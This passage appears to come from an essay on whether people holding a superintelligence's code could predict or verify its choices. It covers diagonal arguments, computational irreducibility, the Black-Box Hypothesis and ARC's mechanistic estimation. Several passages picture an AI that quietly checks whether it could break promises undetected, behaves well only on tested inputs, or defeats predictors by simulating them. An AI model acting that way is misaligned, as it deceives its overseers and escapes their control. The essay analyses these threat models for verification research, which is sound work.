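Contrary defeats the predictor by running it, so keeping the prediction secret wouldn't stop it. Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about machines that contradict predictions of their own behaviour, usually as a puzzle about determinism. *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. If you feed it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and vice versa. Anyone could build such a box, and its behaviour is deterministic.

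If you have to feed the box your own prediction, you will be wrong. More time or computing power won't help, because your prediction affects what the box does. If somebody else feeds it a prediction and you keep yours hidden, you will easily be right.

You understand the box's code perfectly. You can say what it will do in response to each prediction, and you can guarantee that it will flash one of its two lights. The only thing you can't do is tell it a true prediction about itself. A guarantee about a superintelligence wouldn't necessarily run into this problem, because it can cover what the agent does in response to every possible prediction.

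Contrary is more troublesome than the box because it computes the prediction itself and doesn't need to be given it. Ismael mentions that the philosopher Michael Scriven considered a similar device in 1965, which has the same information as the predictor and simulates the predictor's calculation. Speed does matter here. If the predictor uses more computation than the device can manage before it has to act, the device can't compute the prediction in time to contradict it, and a hidden prediction can be correct.

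Secrecy therefore works well for a reader with more computing power than the agent. People facing a superintelligence would have less, so it could run any predictor they could, provided it knew or guessed which one they were using and what data they had given it. They would have to keep the method secret as well as the result, which would be hard if the method came from published research.

They would also have to avoid acting on the prediction in any way that the agent could notice. If they predicted that the superintelligence would take over a particular power station and posted guards there, the guards' presence would reveal the prediction. Ismael observes that such effects hardly matter when predicting the tides but are very disruptive in social life, where published election forecasts can influence who votes. A prediction they could never act on would be of little use in enforcing an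 agreement.

These results matter only if the agent has some reason to defeat predictions. The diagonal argument requires only that a program like Contrary could exist. Whether a given superintelligence would behave like Contrary depends on its goals, and one that meant to keep its agreement might prefer to be predictable.

Ismael's solution to the puzzle also points to a limit on the reader's data. Suppose you want to know what an agent near you will do in a year. An event happening now half a light-year away could affect the agent before then, but no signal from it can have reached you yet. So even in a deterministic universe, nobody inside it can be sure they have gathered everything that will influence the agent's choice. A guarantee that covers all inputs avoids this limit.

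### How complex a predictor has to be

The results so far concern how much time prediction takes. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Shane Legg studies how complex a predictor must be when it has unlimited time and memory. The predictor reads an endless sequence of 0s and 1s generated by a program, and predicts each symbol before it appears. It has learned the sequence if, after some point, it makes no more mistakes. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and Legg measures the complexity of a predictor in the same way.

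Much the same reasoning shows that no predictor can learn every sequence. Given any predictor, we can build a sequence one symbol at a time, making each symbol the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the symbols so far. The predictor is then wrong every time.

The program that generates this sequence consists of the predictor plus a short loop that reverses its guesses. If the predictor is 10,000 bits long and the loop adds 200, the sequence has a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. So a 10,000-bit predictor can't learn all sequences of complexity up to 10,200 bits. In general, Legg proves that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of about *n* or more. He also proves that some predictor only slightly more complex than *n* can learn them all.

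Allowing the predictor to give probabilities doesn't avoid the problem. The loop can always output whichever symbol the predictor gives the lower probability, and the predictor then does no better than random guessing. So no general forecaster gives useful probabilities for every agent, even to a reader who only wants the probability of a kind of choice.

Legg shows that a simple reader can sometimes predict a complex agent. A sequence that repeats the same million random bits forever is extremely complex, since no short program generates it, yet a very simple predictor can learn it by detecting the repetition. The theorem is about predictors that handle all sequences up to some complexity, and a complex agent might still behave in a regular way.

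Legg's predictor also sees only the outputs. Someone with the code of a sequence's generator can predict the sequence perfectly from the first symbol, using a short program that runs that code. They still need all the complexity that the theorem requires, but the code supplies it. For people who had a superintelligence's code, then, complexity in Legg's sense wouldn't be the obstacle. Computation time could be, and Legg notes that his argument carries over to complexity measures that include it, because reversing a single symbol takes almost no time.

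### Limits that nobody has proved

The theorems above don't depend on any unproved assumption, but many other claims about the difficulty of checking code do. The most important such assumption is that P is different from NP. Roughly, P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check quickly. Most experts believe that some problems in NP are not in P.

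The standard example is 3-SAT. You have a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three statements to hold, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is false, or *c* is true". You want to know whether any choice of true and false for the variables meets all the conditions. Checking a proposed choice is easy, but with *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices to try.

Suppose an agent takes inputs of a fixed size and decides within a fixed number of steps, and you want to guarantee that it won't seize resources on any such input. You can write a list of conditions on true/false variables that describe the agent's computation and require it to end with the agent seizing resources. Any assignment of values that meets all the conditions gives you an input on which the agent does so. If no assignment meets them all, the guarantee holds. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore let readers check such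 guarantees quickly for any agent whose list they could write down.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. On 6 October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 major open problems in mathematics. But *Open No More* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, notes that none of the manuscripts brought P versus NP closer to an answer.

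In late October OpenAI published a refutation of a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, including a computer-checked proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the hypothesis in 1999. It held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps, where *c* is a fixed number above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm's exponent is proportional to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which grows a little more slowly than *n*. Researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard, and those arguments no longer work.

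The refutation hardly changes what anyone can do with an agent's code. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input anywhere near that size. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the methods people already use to solve such problems in practice. It is also poorly suited to code, because the list of conditions needs variables for the agent's intermediate results as well as its inputs. There are usually far more intermediate results than inputs, so even with a small saving in the exponent, the algorithm could easily be slower than trying all the inputs.

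The time hierarchy theorem does not depend on any assumption about 3-SAT, so it would hold even if P equaled NP. Readers might then be able to check quickly whether a guarantee holds for all inputs, but they would still have no general way to predict what an agent does on one input in clearly fewer steps than the agent takes.

### Less memory but more time

Some recent theorems reduce the memory needed to reproduce a computation's result, though not necessarily the time. In 2025 the computer scientist Ryan Williams proved that a computer can reproduce the result of any *T*-step computation with memory that grows roughly as √*T*. For a trillion steps, that is about a million units of memory, ignoring constant factors. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which lists results that OpenAI released in October 2026, includes one called "One-tape time simulation in two-fifths-power space". It concerns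 Turing machines with a single tape, and a trillion to the power of two-fifths is about 63,000.

These simulations save memory by discarding intermediate results, which makes them slower. A computer can erase a result and reuse the memory, but if it needs the result later, it has to repeat the steps that produced it. Suppose each result depends on two earlier ones and the computer keeps neither. It must then recompute both, and each of those depends on two more, so after 20 levels it is doing over a million recalculations. Williams's method uses memory much more cleverly, but it still takes far more steps than the original computation. The diagonal argument guarantees that no such method could save time for every program.

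The theorems mean that a reader with a small computer could in principle compute an agent's decision using much less memory than the agent used. But the agent would have made the decision, and probably acted on it, long before the reader's computer finished.

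## Can some programs only be run, and are intelligent agents among them?

The time hierarchy theorem proves that some programs have no shortcut, but theorists have to construct those programs specially. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the early 1980s that a great many ordinary processes have no shortcut either. He calls them computationally irreducible, because finding their later states takes about as much work as going through the earlier ones. If intelligent agents are like this, people who had a superintelligence's code could learn its exact choices only by running it or doing about as much computation in some other way.

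### Rule 30

Wolfram's favourite example starts with an endless row of cells, each black (1) or white (0). A fixed rule produces the next row from it, then the row after that, and so on. Computer scientists call such a system a cellular automaton. In the one named Rule 30, each new cell depends on the cell directly above it (the centre) and that cell's two neighbours:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

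OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is.

If the first row has a single 1 and 0s everywhere else, the next row is 111. The middle cell of the row after that has three 1s above it. Centre OR right is 1, and left XOR that result is 1 XOR 1, or 0. The cell to its left has 0, 1, 1 above it, which gives 0 XOR 1, or 1. Working out all five cells gives 11001. The table shows the first few rows next to those of another automaton, Rule 90, in which a new cell is left XOR right.

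| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut through Pascal's triangle, the table of binomial coefficients. Each number in the triangle is the sum of the two above it, so it is odd exactly when one of those two is odd and the other is even, which is the same as XOR. If you write 1 for each odd number and 0 for each even number, and put a 0 in each gap between numbers, you get the pattern Rule 90 produces. For example, row 4 of the triangle is 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, which becomes 100000001.

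The number at position *k* in row *n*, counting from zero, is odd exactly when *n* written in binary has a 1 everywhere that *k* does. For row 1,000,000, checking this means comparing 20 binary digits, whereas building the pattern row by row takes about a trillion cell updates.

Nobody has found a comparable way to calculate Rule 30 directly, although its rule is hardly more complicated. If the three cells above are *p*, *q* and *r*, the new cell is the remainder when *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* is divided by 2. Without the *qr* term, this would be Rule 150, which mathematicians can also calculate directly.

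You can still be certain of some things about Rule 30 without running it. The cell at the left end of each new row always has 0, 0, 1 above it, and the cell at the right end has 1, 0, 0. The rule turns both into a 1, so every row begins and ends with a 1.

### The unclaimed prize

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $30,000 for the answers to three questions about the centre column, which runs straight down from the starting 1. The questions are whether the column ever starts repeating, whether 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the *n*th cell takes work at least proportional to *n*. All three were still open in October 2026, according to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, a web page about an attempt to answer the first. So nobody has yet proved that Rule 30, the standard example of an irreducible process, is irreducible.

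Wolfram strongly suspects that it is. He has looked for patterns in the column with many statistical tests and has tried to find a neural network that could produce it with less computation, without success. Of the first billion cells, 500,025,038 are black.

This is fairly weak evidence, since a process can look random for a long time and then become regular. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps, then settles on a single colour for at least a million steps. People have also been wrong about what a calculation requires. Mathematicians assumed that nobody could compute a distant digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, until Simon Plouffe found a way to do it for binary digits in 1995.

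A single fast program would prove that Rule 30 has a shortcut, but proving that it has none requires ruling out every possible fast program. Wolfram notes that the known results of this kind are mostly very weak. Many show little more than that a program needs enough time to read its input.

A "yes" to the third question wouldn't show that Rule 30 can only be run, either. Running the rule for *n* steps takes about *n*² cell updates, so reaching the millionth cell of the centre column takes about a trillion. The question is only whether finding that cell takes at least about a million steps. The answer could still be "yes" if a program could find it in a billion steps, a thousand times faster than running the rule. Wolfram calls his threshold somewhat arbitrary and doesn't doubt that regularities in the pattern could bring the work below *n*². So if any saving counts as a shortcut, he expects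 Rule 30 to have a modest one.

### A formal definition

Irreducibility is also hard to define exactly. Suppose a program runs Rule 30 with black and white swapped, then swaps them back at the end. It never produces the intermediate rows of Rule 30, but nobody would call it a shortcut. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) proposed a definition that accounts for programs like this. It applies to any function *f* that gives a result for each whole number *n*, such as the *n*th row of an automaton.

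1. An enumerator for *f* is a program that, given *n*, writes out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on up to *f*(*n*).
2. An approximate enumerator writes out other results, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on, but a second program can turn each *r*ᵢ into *f*(*i*). The conversion must take much less time than the fastest enumerator spends on an average result.
3. The function is computationally irreducible if every program that computes it is an approximate enumerator.

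Zwirn and Delahaye prove that if *f* is irreducible, no program can compute it more than a constant factor faster than the fastest enumerator. Suppose some program did. It would have to be an approximate enumerator, so you could make it convert each *r*ᵢ into *f*(*i*) as it went along. The conversions would add almost nothing to its running time, so you would have an enumerator faster than the fastest one, which is impossible.

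Taken literally, the second condition is too strict even for the negative version of Rule 30, since swapping the colours of a row takes about as long as calculating it. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) uses a looser condition that lets the conversion take about as long as an average step. The proof still works, because the conversions then multiply the running time by at most a constant.

The theorem describes what would follow if a function were irreducible, but doesn't show that any function is. Zwirn and Delahaye's candidates included Rule 30 and 2ⁿ written in decimal. The second is a poor candidate because you can get 2¹⁰⁰⁰ by squaring 2⁵⁰⁰, get that by squaring 2²⁵⁰, and so on, which takes 14 multiplications instead of 999. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, acknowledges the same problem for powers of 3. Ten years later, he still described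 the existence of irreducible functions as an open problem.

The time hierarchy theorem doesn't fill this gap because it concerns only time, while Zwirn and Delahaye's definition also requires every method to compute something close to all the earlier results along the way.

### Whether a predictor has to contain the agent

Krumm and Müller set speed aside and ask what a successful prediction must contain. They imagine a cook called John, who can make thousands of different breakfasts. One night, scientists scan his brain and his apartment, then lock a computer in a safe to simulate both. In the morning, John remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. The scientists open the safe and find that the computer predicted the same dish.

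Krumm and Müller think John's free will depends on whether the computer had to go through something that corresponds to his memory of his wife, not on whether it finished before or after breakfast. If nearly every way of reproducing his choices has to include such things, they say John has "computational sourcehood". He is then the source of his choices even in a deterministic world, because nearly every process that reproduces them contains a near-exact copy of him.

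They conjecture that this is typical of programs, but they had to allow exceptions because some programs waste effort. One example program spends a very long time finding a large prime number and then stops without printing anything. A computer that recognised this program could skip the search and stop immediately.

They had more trouble defining what it means for a computer to contain a copy of a program. One natural requirement, that there be a simple method for reading the program's current state from the computer's memory, is too weak. A computer might do nothing except make one mark at every step, like a clock. You could count the marks and run John's program for that many steps yourself to get his state at that moment. This method is fast relative to the number of marks, so it is simple by a common standard, and the clock would count as containing John.

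Krumm and Müller also describe a computer that does simulate John step by step, but encrypts its memory and decrypts only the part it is working on. No simple method could read his state from that memory, so this computer would not count as containing him. If the standard for simplicity were loosened, the computer would count, but so would the clock, as before. They suggest instead requiring that similar states of the program correspond to similar states of the computer, but they didn't manage to define "similar" precisely and left the conjecture unsettled.

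If the conjecture holds for a superintelligence, a general method for finding its exact choices would in effect run it. People who used the method would have a second superintelligence on their own hardware, working through the same plans as the first, and would need to make sure it couldn't act on them. As with the encrypted computer, they might get the right answer without being able to follow how it was reached.

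The conjecture leaves some room for methods that take less computation. It is about computers that can reproduce every program's output, so a predictor built for one agent might not need to contain a copy of it. It also covers only exact outputs, and a reader may want a less detailed prediction.

### Coarse descriptions

Krumm and Müller point out that Kepler's laws predict a gas planet's orbit quite accurately without tracking its molecules. Similarly, according to Zwirn's summary, Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some cellular automata that seem irreducible have properties that people can predict by coarse-graining, which means describing the automaton in less detail. These predictions therefore leave out what happens at small scales.

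Some features of a program's behaviour can be easy to predict even when others are not. In a hypothetical automaton, each cell has a colour and may also carry a flag. The colours follow Rule 30, and every flag moves one cell to the right at each step. As far as anyone knows, finding all the colours after a million steps would take an enormous amount of work, but finding the flags only requires adding a million to each starting position. Here the predictable part is obvious from the rule. Usually someone has to discover a description that doesn't depend on the unpredictable details, and there may not be one.

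Zwirn adds that Rule 30 seems impossible to coarse-grain. Parts of it are still predictable. White triangles line its right edge, and Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler gives a simple rule for their widths. The width of a triangle that starts at an even-numbered row depends only on how many times the row number can be divided by 2. This holds for every such row, however far down, but it doesn't cover the centre column.

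### Are agents irreducible?

In a passage from *A New Kind of Science* that Krumm and Müller quote, Wolfram says he strongly suspects that human behaviour corresponds to an irreducible computation, one whose outcome can only be found by running it. He believes this is why people appear to have free will. He was extending to brains what he had seen in simple programs such as Rule 30, and nobody has proved irreducibility even for those programs.

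The fact that a superintelligence could carry out any computation doesn't imply that it is irreducible. Matthew Cook proved that another automaton, Rule 110, can carry out any computation if you choose the right starting row. But Wolfram points out that you can't tell from such a result how hard it is to predict what happens from one particular starting row. If Rule 110 starts with all 0s, for instance, it stays that way forever.

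Efficiency provides a better argument. Suppose people found a program that gave all of a superintelligence's choices in a tenth of the steps. The superintelligence could run that program itself, and either decide ten times faster or use the saved time to think further ahead. So a capable agent should already have adopted every shortcut it could find to its own decisions, and less capable people reading its code would be unlikely to find one it had missed. Krumm and Müller hint at something similar when they name inefficient programs as the likely exceptions to their conjecture.

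This argument applies only to agents that can redesign themselves and would gain enough by doing so. A typical language model does about as much arithmetic to produce an obvious next word as a difficult one, so there is plenty of room to reduce its computation. Researchers have also trained networks to imitate searches that require much more computation than the networks do.

In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?*, Wolfram (2026) finds language models most useful for searching the whole of published mathematics and connecting results nobody had put together. He thinks the models contain something like a representation of the ideas in millions of papers and books, in a way that scientists don't yet understand. He also distinguishes what modern AI does from pure computation. If scientists don't understand how a model works, they are unlikely to know of a shortcut to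 its answers. But not knowing of a shortcut is no better evidence of irreducibility than the failure to find a pattern in Rule 30.

The efficiency argument also covers only shortcuts to the agent's complete choice, a limit that matters more for an agreement with a superintelligence. An agent has to produce an actual move or sentence, and knowing that the move will win or that the sentence will be true isn't enough to produce it. A shortcut to a fact like this may be of little use to the agent, so even a perfectly efficient agent could leave it for others to find. For example, the number-doubling program might be the fastest way to get its results, yet anyone can see that they will all be even.

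Goals, habits and rules can provide partial shortcuts of this kind, as with the drive to the airport and Lloyd's lunch order. Rule 30 has no goal, so there is no similar shortcut for predicting its centre column. A superintelligence might therefore take far more computation to run than Rule 30 and still be easier to predict in the ways people care about.

Very simple systems can also settle into regular behaviour. Langton's ant moves around a grid of black and white squares. It turns right on a black square and left on a white one, and changes the colour of each square before it moves. On a grid that starts out all white, its path looks random for about 10,000 steps. Then it begins repeating a pattern of 104 steps that moves it in a straight line forever. On this grid the ant seems a doubtful candidate for irreducibility, although Zwirn lists it as one. Once you know the pattern, you can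 work out where the ant will be after a trillion steps with little more than a division. The pattern is hard to guess from the two rules, though, and people discovered it only by running the ant.

An agent's habit is a less reliable guide than an exact coarse description of an automaton, which holds for every starting row. "This agent keeps its promises" may only summarise what the agent has done so far. Suppose one superintelligence keeps its promises whatever happens, while another regularly calculates whether it could get away with breaking them and has so far always concluded that it couldn't. The same description fits both records. To predict when the second will break a promise, a reader might have to do its whole calculation, including everything it takes into account about the people trying to stop it.

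## Does the code tell a reader more than watching the agent does?

Two superintelligences could have the same record of kept promises even if only one of them has code that calculates whether it could get away with breaking a promise. Someone who reads the code might therefore learn something that no observer could learn from the record.

Computer scientists study this question by comparing black-box access to a program, which lets you try any input and see the output, with white-box access, which also gives you the code. Watching an agent usually gives you less than black-box access, because you see only the situations that actually arise. If you have the code and a computer that can run it, you can try the agent in any situation you can describe, including one in which it could break a promise without anyone finding out. That is a large advantage, but it comes from running the code, and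 it is harder to say whether reading the code adds anything more.

### One bad input

Suppose a program takes an input of *n* bits and outputs 1 if the agent would seize something in the human half of the universe, and 0 otherwise. You want to know whether it ever outputs 1. With black-box access you can only try inputs, and if just one of the 2^*n* inputs gives a 1, you will probably have to try a large share of them to find it. For 100 bits, trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) points out that choosing inputs at random doesn't help. Even a quantum computer needs about 2^(*n*/2) trials, which at the same speed would take under two weeks for 100 bits but about 40 trillion years for 200.

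When the reader has the code, the question becomes a problem called Circuit-SAT. A circuit is a network of simple gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT. Any program that takes inputs of a fixed size and stops after a fixed number of steps has an equivalent circuit. Nobody knows how hard Circuit-SAT is. It might take about 2^*n* steps in the worst case, or there might be an undiscovered fast method.

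For some kinds of code, reading clearly tells you more than watching. If a program outputs 1 only when its input matches a 100-bit password, and the password is written in the code, you can look it up. Impagliazzo and colleagues mention a more general case, essentially a flow chart that asks about each of its *n* input bits at most once. To find out whether it can output 1, you follow the arrows from the start and see whether any route ends at a 1. Every route corresponds to a possible input because no bit comes up twice, so no two answers can conflict. Checking the routes takes little longer than reading the chart, while someone who can only run the program may need about 2^*n* trials.

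For other kinds of program, the code adds little. If a formula uses only ANDs and ORs and each of its *n* inputs appears once, you can work out the whole formula from about *n*² well-chosen trials. With 100 inputs, you could write the code yourself after roughly 10,000 trials.

### The Black-Box Hypothesis

Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010) conjectured in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* that, for circuits in general, reading the code never gives a decisive advantage over observing the outputs. Other researchers now call this the Black-Box Hypothesis. It concerns properties that any two circuits share if they always give the same outputs. According to the hypothesis, if an efficient method can decide such a property from the code, another can decide it from black-box access and an upper limit on the circuit's size. An efficient method here is one whose running time grows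 no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size, and it may make random choices as long as it is right more than two-thirds of the time.

Barak and colleagues meant the hypothesis as a counterpart to Rice's theorem for programs that always finish. They couldn't simply replace "no method" in the theorem with "no efficient method", because some properties of these programs are easy to decide. For example, you can tell from a circuit's code whether it outputs 0 when every input bit is 0. But you can also find that out by running the circuit once, so this property doesn't contradict the hypothesis.

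If the hypothesis is true, P and NP differ. Finding out whether a circuit ever outputs 1 takes about 2^*n* trials with black-box access, so the hypothesis implies that no efficient method can find this out from the code either. Proving the hypothesis is therefore at least as hard as proving that P and NP differ. The hypothesis is about methods that work on every circuit, so even a proof would leave open whether people could understand a particular agent. An agent built like the flow chart would still be easy to read.

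Barak and colleagues refuted a "promise" version, in which the method has to work only on circuits from a certain family and the reader knows that the circuit belongs to it. Their refutation assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

The idea is easiest to see with two programs. Program C contains two long secret numbers, α and β. It outputs β if you give it α, and 0 if you give it anything else. Program D takes another program's code as its input, and outputs 1 if that program turns α into β. If you can only run C and D, you would have to guess α to get anything but 0 from C, so you can't tell C from a program that always outputs 0. If you have C's code, you can give it to D, which will output 1. D would do the same for any other code that behaves like C, so rewriting C's code can't hide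 the answer. Combining C and D into a single circuit is more complicated and involves encryption, which depends on one-way functions.

Contrary used programs' own code to defeat a predictor, whereas here much the same trick helps the reader. But C and D are artificial, and the proof doesn't show that ordinary code reveals anything you couldn't discover by running it.

### Why a counterexample would be powerful

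Refuting the original hypothesis is probably hard too. Suppose someone found an efficient method for telling, from any circuit's code, whether the number of inputs that give a 1 is odd or even. This sounds much less useful than knowing whether there are any such inputs. Impagliazzo and colleagues explain how to get one from the other:

1. Take a circuit that might output 1 on some inputs, and add random conditions that an input must also meet. A few conditions exclude some of the inputs, and many conditions exclude nearly all of them.
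2. By varying the number of conditions, make a list of *n* new circuits. If the original ever outputs 1, there is at least a 50% chance that some circuit on the list does so for exactly one input.
3. Use the method on every circuit in the list. If the original never outputs 1, all the counts are zero, which is even. If one of the circuits has exactly one such input, its count is odd.
4. Repeat with new random conditions. After 20 rounds, the chance of missing an existing input is less than one in a million.

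Impagliazzo and colleagues prove a similar result for every property that depends only on how many inputs give a 1, except those that all circuits have or all lack. An efficient way to read any such property from code would give an efficient way to solve Circuit-SAT, given a suitable hint for each input size. Some other counterexamples to the hypothesis would give a slower method that still takes far fewer than 2^*n* steps. They conjecture that the hypothesis is false exactly when Circuit-SAT is at least somewhat easy. If they are right, reading code gives a general advantage only if it also makes it easier to find a single bad input among 2^*n*.

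Chapman and Williams (2021), in *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds*, called the hypothesis "still a major open problem", and it still seems to be open. They proved versions of it for very weak readers, such as circuits with a fixed number of layers, which can't determine whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. Their proof uses programs that each contain a long string, check whether it has an odd number of 1s, and then behave like one of two simpler programs depending on the answer. A reader that could determine such a program's behaviour from its code could also determine whether the number of 1s is odd, which these readers can't do. So the only properties of behaviour that they can decide for every program are those that all programs have or all lack.

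Readers this weak learn more from watching the program than from reading its code. Watching it run once, on an input where the two simpler programs differ, shows them which one it is behaving like. People with a superintelligence's code could be in a similar position if its choice depended on a calculation too long for them to repeat. But Chapman and Williams's theorem doesn't show that they would be, because it concerns readers who have to handle every program, including ones designed to be difficult.

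### Why the new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't settle this

The 3-SAT algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis is little help with Circuit-SAT, because converting a circuit to 3-SAT adds variables for intermediate results. A circuit with 100 inputs and a million gates becomes a 3-SAT problem with about a million variables. Trying all the inputs takes 2¹⁰⁰ runs, so a 3-SAT algorithm would have to reduce its exponent from a million to about 100 to compete. The new algorithm reduces it by a factor of less than five, and also has enormous constants. Computational Complexity notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem either, for the same reason.

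Strassle (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, has since extended the method to problems in which each condition is itself a circuit, as long as no condition involves more than *n*^0.9 of the *n* variables, or about 250,000 out of a million. The result doesn't cover Circuit-SAT, which allows a single circuit that depends on all the variables. According to *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026), the new algorithms don't reduce the exponent by a fixed power, for example from *L* to *L*^0.99 for an input of length *L*. They therefore don't contradict the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a more cautious conjecture that no algorithm can achieve such a reduction.

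The refutation does weaken one reason for thinking that the Black-Box Hypothesis is hard to disprove. In 2017, Impagliazzo and colleagues could point out that some counterexamples would contradict a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which most experts then believed. That contradiction is no longer a good reason to doubt that such counterexamples exist.

### Estimating how often

Finding out whether an agent ever seizes something may be infeasible even when we can estimate how often it would. The obvious way to estimate this is sampling: run the agent on many random inputs and count how often it happens. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI safety, is trying to do better than sampling by using the agent's code.

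ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose a detector labels an agent's output as catastrophic only if it meets three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who ran the agent until the detector went off would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with about a million runs, then multiply the results, for a total of about three million runs. This figure is rough, since a million runs would show each condition only about once. Estimating each probability to within 10% would take about 100 times as many runs, still far fewer than 10¹⁸.

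The estimate depends on the conditions being independent. Suppose the conditions are that a superintelligence can seize something, that nobody is watching, and that nobody could punish it. An agent looking for an opportunity might bring about all three at once. If they always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. A reader who checked all three conditions on each of three million runs would have about a 95% chance of seeing them hold together and discovering the mistake. But if they held together for only one input in a billion, the true probability would still be a billion times higher than the estimate, and three million runs would almost certainly include no such case. The reader would have to look for that weaker link in the code.

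ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle. It concerns a program called an estimator, which takes a network's weights and an explanation of their structure, and estimates the network's average output over random inputs. The user also chooses a tolerance, ε, and a smaller ε means a more precise estimate. According to the principle, every network design has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about as long as the weights or shorter, such that the estimator

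- takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network would;
- is at least as accurate as sampling with 1/ε² runs, which has an expected squared error of ε² times the variance of the outputs;
- is "mechanistic".

As it stands, this has a loophole. The explanation could leave out the network's structure and just state the average output, which the estimator would then copy. ARC's fix resembles an exam in which students may bring notes but don't know the questions. Part of the input, *c*, now sets the question, and the explanation has to be ready before anyone picks *c* at random. If *G*(*c*) is the estimate, *m*(*c*) is the true average over the rest of the input, and *v*(*c*) is the variance, the accuracy requirement becomes:

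average over *c* of (*G*(*c*) − *m*(*c*))² ≤ ε² × average over *c* of *v*(*c*)

The principle requires only that the estimator match sampling, because some facts about a network have no explanation beyond chance. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first 10 affect its output, and it happens to output 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation can include the fact that only 10 bits matter, but the estimator still has to check the combinations. If it has time for only half of them, it can assume that the rest split evenly between 0 and 1, which is only slightly better than sampling. ARC expects a method that at least matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained ones, which have far more structure to exploit.

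### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly, a mechanistic estimator must never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose a network takes *n*-bit inputs, a crude analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0, and running it on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1. A mechanistic estimator would return 100/2^*n*, which is almost zero for large *n*, because the runs show the output for only those 100 inputs. It could return 1 only with an explanation of why the network always outputs 1.

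This would be a foolish way to estimate how often a coin lands heads, but it makes more sense for a system trained to look good, which may behave well on every input that anyone tries and badly on others. The superintelligence that would break its promise if it could get away with it has a perfect record for this reason. A mechanistic estimator would not count that record as evidence. It would have to determine why the superintelligence had kept its promises, which might also show when it would stop keeping them.

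### Random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Its 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes estimating the average output of a network with *n* neurons in each layer and every weight drawn at random. The average is taken over random inputs drawn from a bell curve.

Running such a network takes about *n*² multiplications per layer, so sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². ARC's best algorithm doesn't run the network and takes time proportional to *n*/ε², faster by a factor of *n*. This holds for a fixed number of layers and for fairly precise estimates, with ε about 1/*n* or smaller.

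Each neuron in a wide layer adds up contributions from many others, so its total over random inputs roughly follows a bell curve. The algorithm uses this to work out the means, variances and correlations in the first layer from the means and variances of the inputs. It then works out each later layer from the one before it, up to the output. It also tracks the departures from a bell curve that matter most.

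The theory doesn't guarantee an advantage at any particular width, so the researchers tested for one. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, though, because nobody had optimized them for the hardware. The computation they need also grows faster with the number of layers than sampling's does.

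The results for rare outputs may matter more for safety. Sampling an agent *N* times is nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in *N*, because none will probably occur in the sample. With about the same amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm was sometimes within 30% of the right answer for events 100 times rarer than that. At that rate, the arithmetic needed for a million runs would give a decent estimate of the probability of something that happens once in 100 million runs.

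Reading the weights can therefore take less computation than running the network. This is consistent with the diagonal argument, which is about finding the exact output of any program, because ARC's algorithm estimates averages for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports similar results for some other random problems, such as estimating the share of true/false assignments that satisfy a random set of 3-SAT conditions. The new methods roughly match or beat sampling on these problems, but still do worse than sampling on another problem, which involves random tables of 0s and 1s.

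### From random networks to agents

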